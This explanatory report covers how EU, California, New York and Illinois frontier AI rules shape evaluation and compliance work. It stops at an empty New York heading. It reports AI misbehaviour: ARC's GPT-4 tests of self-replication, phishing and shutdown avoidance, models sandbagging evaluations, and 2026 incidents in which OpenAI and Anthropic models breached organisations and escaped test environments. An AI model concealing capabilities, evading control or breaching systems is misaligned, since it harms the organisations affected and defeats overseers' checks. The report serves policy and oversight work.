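# How mandatory frontier AI rules create demand for compliance and evaluation staff

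## What are frontier AI evaluations, and who ran them before the law required them?

Frontier AI evaluations test what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do and how they behave. Developers, governments and independent groups use them to judge whether a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon. For several years, developers ran these tests voluntarily. The law has required developers to assess severe risks, document the assessments and report to regulators since August 2025 in the European Union and since January 2026 in California. Similar duties begin in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Companies and regulators need staff to do the work these duties create.

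The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Most of the state duties fall on large frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of these rules, counted three models above the higher threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. Those figures are outside estimates, so the count is uncertain, but it suggests that these laws cover few employers.

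### From the plan of a test to its result

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something specific that could lead to severe harm, while ordinary benchmarks measure general skills such as mathematics or programming. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing these models, gave designing new biochemical weapons and persuading a person to commit a crime as examples of dangerous capabilities. It called on developers to test for such capabilities during and immediately after training, and to assess separately how controllable the model is.

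One early test shows the steps. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. OpenAI described the work in GPT-4's system card, a document on risks and tests published with the model. ARC began with a possible harm. A model that could copy itself to new computers, obtain money and avoid shutdown might escape its developer's control. Nobody can safely test that whole scenario, so ARC broke it into smaller tasks that such a model would need to manage. These included setting up a language model on a new server, running a phishing attack (a fraud by fake message) against a particular person, and hiring a human through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

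A chatbot that can only reply with text will fail most of these tasks because it has no way to carry them out, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in several steps and delegate work to copies of itself. Evaluators call this elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. With this set-up, ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

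ARC's result shows only that the versions it tested failed with the tools and effort it used. ARC could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further for the tasks. It also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle more text at once and solved some problems better. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, treats test results as estimates of a lower bound on an AI system's capability. A system that completes a dangerous task has at least that much capability, but one that fails may be more capable than the test showed, and a better tester might have found this.

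Under the same theoretical model, a testing programme that grows over time should divide its investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe capabilities. Tests near the frontier allow steady tracking of progress, and the more severe ones limit how late testers notice that an AI model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress and competition between developers can both prevent testing resources from being built up or keep people from acting on the results. These conclusions are derived from first principles and not from a record of actual testing, but they give a reason to expect that a single round of tests at launch will be inadequate and that the work needs a standing team.

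### Testing under voluntary promises

Before the law required frontier AI evaluations, developers ran most of them in-house. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both were safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. Each company named capabilities that would worry it, tested its models for them, and said what safeguards it would add if a model came close to having them. At least on paper, the test results therefore informed decisions about safeguards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how regulators might approach frontier AI, reports a survey of 51 experts in AI safety and governance in which 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that leading laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities.

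At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies jointly promised to evaluate their models by signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories. Governments also began testing models. In August 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before release.

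Companies kept the promises unevenly. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The index depends heavily on disclosure, so a company that tested thoroughly but published little could score badly. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both graders favour stronger safety measures, which is a reason for some caution about their grades, but less about the count of companies that reported testing.

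Developers also decided what outside testers could see. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which can weaken both the rigour of a test and confidence in its result. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, black-box, a tester has minimal information and can do little more than send the model inputs and read its outputs. At the highest, white-box, a tester has comprehensive information and can examine the model's internal workings. ARC's test of GPT-4 would probably fall near the bottom of that scale. They wrote in January 2026, five months after the EU duties began, so the problem did not end with the voluntary period.

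### What a legal duty adds

The findings in California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 therefore requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The developer still chooses most of the contents, and the document may read much as it did before, but anyone who suspects the company of ignoring it can now allege a violation of the law.

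Under a voluntary promise, outsiders could read the published framework, compare it with the published test results and complain, but they had no right to ask for more. False public statements may have carried some risk under general consumer or securities law, but a company could rewrite an inconvenient promise. In California, the Attorney General can now sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. The penalty clause, which Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) reproduces, allows up to $1 million per violation and lets only the Attorney General bring the case. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum penalty would be only 0.2% of annual revenue, although violations can add up and a public lawsuit has its own costs.

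The EU can go further. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers of its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine a company. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a company with $500 million in turnover could face a fine more than ten times California's maximum for one violation.

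Companies had to comply with the EU's AI rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them until August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies, so regulators could already do some checking and companies needed staff who could answer their questions.

Records matter here as much as penalties. A research team can abandon a failed experiment and keep a few notes, but a company under a legal duty has to be able to show, perhaps years later, which version of a model it tested, what it found and who decided to proceed, so someone has to be responsible for the records. CSIS reports that the state bills it compared generally require developers to keep compliance documents for the life of the model plus five years, compared with ten years in the EU. The California text is narrower and requires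 a developer that blacks out part of a published document to keep the full version for five years.

### The four rule sets, by date

The state laws grew out of a failed California bill, SB 1047, which would also have bound companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the legislature passed the lighter SB 53 a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a negotiated amendment that replaced its text with one closer to California's (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Illinois came third (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The later New York dates come from a news report, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

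| Date | Rule set | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | EU | Legislators enact the AI Act | CSIS |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties begin for providers of the most advanced models | European Commission |
| 29 September 2025 | California | SB 53 becomes law | AGORA |
| 19 December 2025 | New York | Hochul signs the first RAISE Act | Mondaq |
| January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect | Infobae |
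| 27 March 2026 | New York | Hochul signs the final version | Mondaq |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois | Governor JB Pritzker signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Levi and colleagues |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | European Commission |
| 10 November 2026 | New York | The state opens its registration portal for large developers | Infobae |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its framework and audit duties until 1 January 2028. In the EU, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025). Employers are therefore hiring to meet staggered deadlines, and demand in any one month may reflect a rule that does not yet apply.

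Congress could still override some state AI laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, was then being revised. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

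### Three kinds of work, and where they sit in a company

Releasing a single model can involve three kinds of work, and a job title does not always make clear which one the holder does. Compliance programme staff turn legal duties into controls, records and filings, usually without running tests. For example, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* recommends that developers write a memorandum recording how the company classified its model, what it assumed about computing power, the revenue of its affiliates, its connections to New York and any exceptions that apply. The writer needs to understand the statute and get reliable figures from engineers, but would have little use for skill at breaking a model's safeguards.

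Required evaluation is testing that a developer must run or report to meet a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires model evaluation directly. California's law requires a company to follow its own framework, so a test becomes compulsory when the company commits to it there. Research evaluation aims to learn what models can do and how to measure it. ARC's work on GPT-4 was research evaluation, since no law required it and nobody yet knew how to test for self-replication. If a large developer wrote the same tasks into its framework today, they would become required evaluation. The same people might run them, but the purpose would be different, and so would the consequences of skipping a task or losing the results.

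Large companies in other industries have an established way to divide responsibility for managing risk, called the three lines of defense model. The first line is the staff who run a risky activity and manage its risks day to day. In an AI company, these would be the researchers and engineers who train and release models. The second line, which usually includes the risk and compliance departments, monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors.

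*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggested ways for AI companies to adopt the three lines model, arguing that it is often unclear who in such a company is responsible for managing risk. It said the model could expose gaps in coverage and help a board oversee management. The paper was a proposal, made before any of the four rule sets applied, and is not evidence of how developers organised themselves. Compliance programme roles fit most naturally in the second line. Evaluators are harder to place, because a team that tests an AI model for its builders belongs to the first line, while a team that can contradict the builders before a release belongs to the second. The independent auditors that Illinois will require are outside all three lines because they work for another firm.

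## What work does the EU Code of Practice require?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models are mainly in two articles. Article 53 applies to nearly every provider of these models. The Commission, quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), says providers must document certain information for regulators and for companies that build on the model, put in place a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

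The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives one set of answers on how long a test should last, what a tester should know and who should approve a release, all of which Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act leave open. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters offer a way to comply with Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter offers a way to comply with Article 55.

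The Transparency and Copyright chapters mostly create work for documentation staff, lawyers and data engineers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory completes a standard form covering details such as the model's licence, architecture, training data and energy use. It keeps the form for ten years and has 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. It also writes a copyright policy, makes its web crawlers (programs that collect pages for training) obey machine-readable refusals from rights holders, and names a contact for their complaints. None of this work requires knowing how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so the demand for evaluators comes from the Safety and Security chapter.

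### Who signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This figure overstates how many companies must do the safety work because, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a provider with no systemic-risk model may also sign the safety chapter.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign the code. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the list of signatories, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

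A non-signatory has the same legal duties as a signatory, but no agreed list of measures to cite as proof of compliance. It has to explain its own method and persuade the AI Office that the method satisfies the Act. The Commission says that signing reduces a provider's administrative burden and gives it more legal certainty. The Commission has an interest in promoting its own Code, but the claim is plausible, and Bertuzzi reported an expectation that signatories would also face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A provider that refuses to sign therefore still needs compliance staff, and may need more of them than if it had signed.

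Few employers need staff for the safety chapter. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or let providers quickly contest the presumption of systemic risk. If the Commission does neither, companies well behind the frontier will need the same kinds of staff as the leading developers.

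### The documents: framework, Model Report and records

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments. Under Commitments 2 to 6, a signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safety and security measures where needed. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The other commitments mostly create documents, reporting lines and deadlines.

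Commitment 1 requires a company to write a Safety and Security Framework. The company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards for each tier and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. Most of these tasks need a technical researcher who can write, and the estimate needs some skill in forecasting.

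The signatory reassesses its framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework. It assesses whether its processes still suit its models and whether it followed them, recording any lapses, the reasons for them and a plan to prevent more. Checking whether it followed its processes resembles a compliance audit, although the company may do this itself. The work suits someone with a compliance background better than a researcher, since the main skills are collecting evidence and questioning colleagues about what they did.

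Commitment 7 requires each signatory to write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the signatory applied, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Someone must therefore watch for those conditions after launch. The report must also include all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring and the methods testers used to elicit the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the results themselves. The signatory must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

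No single employee is likely to know all this. Evaluators can supply the test results, security engineers can describe the protections and research managers can explain the development plans, but someone has to collect the material, notice contradictions and get approval before the deadline. A company could give that job to a technical programme manager or a compliance lead with enough technical knowledge to spot incomplete answers.

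Commitment 10 covers the records behind these documents. A signatory keeps detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations, safety measures and integration into products for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It also records its key decisions on risk and its reasons for choosing particular methods. It can leave these decision records in different places until the AI Office requests them, which saves work at first but can create more later if the engineers who made a decision have left and nobody else can find the file. A separate commitment on serious incidents requires a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

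### Lighter tests and full tests

During development, a signatory runs lighter evaluations at trigger points that it has chosen and justified in its framework. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a decision to give more people access. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the chapter's standards for rigorous testing in Appendix 3. A small engineering team could build a set of automated tests and run it on each new version of a model.

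A company must carry out the full risk assessment process at least before it puts a model on the market, and again when something seriously undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The evaluations in that process must meet the requirements in Appendix 3. A worrying result from a lighter test can lead the company to widen its assessment or start the full process early.

Appendix 3 requires high scientific and technical rigour. Results must be accurate within the test, valid as evidence about the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. Testers must try to elicit the model's full ability, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that a model conceals what it can do (sandbagging). If the company's case for release depends on its safeguards, testers must attack those too, for example by trying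 to remove them by fine-tuning.

ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, so its test would have fallen short of this standard. The standard also changes the mix of staff needed, because an engineer can run an existing benchmark, but showing that its result holds outside the test requires someone who understands the real-world harm.

### What Appendix 3.4 expects of a testing team

Appendix 3.4 is the closest the Code comes to a job description. A testing team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk, and the appendix gives three indicative qualifications:

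- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from work with transferable knowledge.

These criteria are alternatives, and "indicative" means that they guide the judgement of whether a team is qualified and are not required of each tester. A biosecurity analyst with no doctorate could qualify through work experience, and an engineer could qualify by having developed a well-known test for hacking ability. The team as a whole must combine the two kinds of expertise, so a company can pair a virologist who has never evaluated a model with an evaluator who knows little virology. The list still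 favours experienced people, and a recent graduate with neither publications nor relevant work would add little to a team's claim to be qualified.

The appendix also covers the access and information that the team receives from its employer. Access to the model can include its activations (the internal values it computes as it works), gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output), raw output scores and written reasoning. It can also include a version with the fewest safety measures, often called a helpful-only model, which answers requests that the released version would refuse. This would be close to the white-box level that Charnock and colleagues propose, although the appendix requires particular kinds of access only "as appropriate". Testers also receive information such as the model's specification, relevant training data and past results. Greater access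 to the model makes theft or leaks easier, so the company also needs security staff to protect the tests.

The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This covers designing or adapting a test, fixing errors in it, running it and analysing the results. A new method could need longer.

The team must also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, enough staff, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The appendix does not specify how many staff are enough, so a developer can argue that a small team is adequate. The AI Office would then have to show why it is not, perhaps by pointing to tests the team left unfinished or errors it missed.

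The 20-business-day testing period probably affects staffing more than the qualification requirements do. Each of the four risks that every signatory must consider requires different knowledge to test for. Testing for them one after another, at 20 business days each, would take one team 80 business days, or 16 weeks. A company that wants to launch sooner has to test for them at the same time, which takes more specialists, or use methods that justify a shorter period.

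### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the developer's own team. An evaluator must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer and free to reach its own conclusions. It needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and it must agree to protect any confidential material it sees. The developer must give it adequate access, information, time and resources, by the same standards it applies to its own team. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission.

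One of the two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the company already understands well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and nothing else may suggest a material increase in risk. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship probably would not, because a flagship is usually meant to improve on the last one.

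The other exception applies when a company searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The company may then proceed without outside testing, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It must also explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions. How often companies will use this exception depends on how many qualified evaluators exist.

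The exceptions matter less if the AI Act itself requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to the Portuguese news site ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside testers, so a non-signatory such as Meta could dispute her reading. A signatory has less room to do so because it has accepted the Code's Appendix 3.5.

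Outside testing continues after launch. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released versions, and to the matching versions with the fewest safety measures. They publish criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against them for publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory therefore needs someone to assess applications, arrange secure access and deal with the findings.

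### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient, if it suits the risks of the company's models. It resembles the three lines model with a board committee above it:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
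| Ownership: managing the risks of the models | Executives who run research or product, and managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product | Second line |
| Assurance: reporting on whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function | Third line |
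| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board, or another independent body | Board |

The separation in the second row has the clearest effect on hiring. A head of research who also chairs the company's safety committee would not meet this condition, because they would be monitoring risks that their own department creates. The company would need another senior executive, who would need staff in order to disagree with the research department on technical questions. Measure 8.2 also requires the company to give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

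The assurance function reports to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body, with support from external assurance where appropriate. Auditors can check whether a test took place, who approved an exception and whether the Model Report matches the underlying results. But few will have experience of dangerous capability evaluations, so they may need technical help to judge whether the test was any good.

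Signatories can use other arrangements if they still allocate the responsibilities clearly, and the chapter has simpler versions for small and medium-sized companies. The chapter does not specify where evaluators belong. The independent executive's duties include risk assessment, which suggests that evaluators belong in the second line, but research and product heads also manage the assessment process as owners of the risk.

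### One launch, counted back from its date

Suppose a signatory plans to release its most capable model on Monday 1 March 2027 and has no outside evaluator under contract. The calendar below counts weekdays, ignores public holidays and leaves no gaps between steps. The staff in the last column are inferred from what each task involves, since the Code does not name job titles for most tasks.

| Date | Step | Staff it needs |
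|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | A public call for evaluators opens for 20 business days | Programme manager, contracts lawyer, senior evaluator to judge applicants |
| 1 February | 20 business days of outside testing begin, with internal tests alongside | Evaluators, risk specialists, infrastructure and security engineers |
| 15 February | Last day to confirm the framework, two weeks before launch | Framework author, risk executive |
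| 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office a framework confirmed on 15 February | Regulatory affairs or compliance staff |
| 1 March | Launch; the Model Report is due | Report editor, evaluators, approving executives |
| 22 March | Latest date for a full report if the AI Office accepts a delay | Report editor, evaluators |
| 1 September | Six-monthly update of the Model Report | Evaluators, monitoring staff, report editor |
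| 1 March 2028 | Yearly assessment of the framework | Compliance staff |
| 1 March 2037 | End of the minimum period for keeping records | Records manager, lawyer |

Eight weeks covers only the call and the testing, which makes the schedule unrealistically tight. Testing would end on Friday 26 February, leaving the company a weekend to analyse the results, decide whether the risks are acceptable and finish the Model Report. The schedule also allows no time to choose an evaluator or negotiate a contract. If selection took three weeks and analysis another two, the call would have to open on 30 November 2026, 13 weeks before launch. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the company would need more time to improve its safeguards and assess the model again.

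The framework may also be due earlier than the table shows. A signatory has to confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before launch. A company that sent its notification on 4 January would have until 1 February at the latest. A company that already has a framework would have less to do, though it might need to update it for the new model.

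A signatory gets 15 extra business days for the Model Report only if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim version without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any information about material changes in systemic risk. The hardest part to write is therefore still due at launch, and the extra time mainly helps with the supporting detail.

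Developers can legitimately shorten the schedule by looking for evaluators during training, or by keeping qualified ones under long-term contracts and skipping the public call, which is only one example of how to search. Either choice moves work from the weeks before launch to the rest of the year. Developers can also skip the six-monthly update in some cases, such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed or when they will release a more capable model within a month. A developer that releases several models a year would still have overlapping schedules, which is a reason to employ permanent staff instead of assembling a team for each launch.

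### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office has started by asking questions. A Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

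The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said the questions to the largest companies covered their use of outside experts and their monitoring of models after release.

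Another set of requests went to more than 30 AI companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Early enforcement has therefore reached more than the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters expected to do safety work, but the work it creates for the others is on copyright and documentation. Each request comes with a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so the staff who draft the reply need quick access to reliable records. If an answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

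The AI Office has since asked about specific incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests. The Commission first contacted both companies in October and sent further questions on 6 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that officials asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, developers would need engineers who can detect incidents as well as more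 people to write the reports.

The companies may contest whether the Act applies to these cases. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Code is clearer, because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to contain models in isolated environments. The dispute could still affect whether a company can treat the safety of its internal tests as a legal duty, which would require staff and records, or as a matter for its research managers.

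Draft procedural rules would make old records more important. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Code's retention period is also ten years, although the two periods need not begin on the same day. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

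No fine under these rules had become public by early December 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported then, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

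## What work do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

The California, New York and Illinois laws require a large frontier developer to publish documents about severe risks, keep the promises in those documents and report serious incidents. Much of the work is the same in all three states because New York and Illinois copied most of the wording of California's SB 53. The laws let the company decide how long a test should last and what a tester should know, while the Code of Practice sets expectations for both.

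All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. This list omits harmful manipulation, which the Code's signatories must always assess, so a developer may need specialists in persuasion to comply with the EU's rules but not with the state laws.

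### The documents SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the response to incidents. One author would need help from evaluators, security engineers and managers to write it. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

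The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A company can put all this in a system card, which the leading developers already published, so the law adds little writing for them but requires more checking because the state can now sue over the contents.

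Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Engineers may use a model for months before its public release, for example to write code, so this work continues between launches. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Since the requirement covers "any" assessment, a developer that made none in a quarter might have nothing to send, although its framework must still explain how it assesses internal use.

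Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish the simple part of the transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The penalty clause covers only large developers, however, so smaller ones have less reason to hire anyone for this work.

### How a developer's own promise becomes binding

SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach using third parties, but does not require them to hire any. A transparency report could state that no outside evaluators were involved. The law also does not prescribe a test, a pass mark or a minimum qualification for testers.

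The law also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about that compliance or about catastrophic risk from its models.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, using a version with its safeguards removed, and to have a safety committee review any score above 40%. Shortly before a launch, that version is not ready, so the evaluators test the ordinary model, which refuses many of the questions and scores 25%. Before 2026, outsiders could have criticised this weak test if they heard about it. Now the company has probably broken its framework. If its transparency report presents the 25% as the result of the promised test, it may also have made a misleading statement. Each violation could cost the company up to $1 million.

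The evaluator's result has therefore become part of a statement with legal consequences. SB 53 limits those consequences. It requires summaries of results, so most of the underlying data can stay private. It penalizes the company and contains no fine for individual evaluators. It also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company should therefore not be fined if an honest test later turns out to have missed something, provided that it can show what its evaluators knew at the time, most obviously from their notes. The exemption covers only statements, so it would not excuse a company for skipping a test that it had promised to run.

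The ban on misleading statements extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a press release or an interview in which an executive calls a model safe. Compliance staff therefore have a reason to compare public remarks with test results, a task few companies would have treated as part of evaluation.

A developer can also change its promises. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so the law apparently lets it drop a test from its framework just before a launch and tell the public afterwards. It would have to give a reason, and the change would look bad. Developers also have an incentive to write promises that are hard to break.

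The main new task for staff is to connect the framework to what people actually do. National Law Review advises developers preparing for New York's similar law to give every commitment an owner and keep evidence of how assessments influenced decisions. A compliance programme manager can do most of this, but evaluators have to read the framework's commitments about their test before they design it, and tell someone when they cannot meet them.

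### What whistleblower protection changes for risk staff

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, to the state. An evaluator who tests models for knowledge of weapons would qualify, and so would an engineer who guards model weights. A compliance manager who runs the framework probably would too. A researcher who measures models' math skills probably would not, and outside evaluators are not the developer's employees. In borderline cases, the wording of a job description could affect whether someone is protected.

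A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting certain concerns, or retaliate against them for doing so. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with power to investigate. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law.

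The protection for reporting violations is especially useful to evaluators because breaking the framework is a violation. The evaluator in the example above could tell the Attorney General that the company had tested the wrong version, without having to show that the model was dangerous. The protection would not cover telling a journalist.

The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A manager who wants to move a critical evaluator to another team would be wise to record the reasons first.

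Large developers must provide a way for covered employees to report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director a report accuses. They need an investigator or lawyer to run this channel who can understand a complaint about a test. Anonymity may be hard to preserve if only four people worked on the test.

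### New York: from required testing to required reporting

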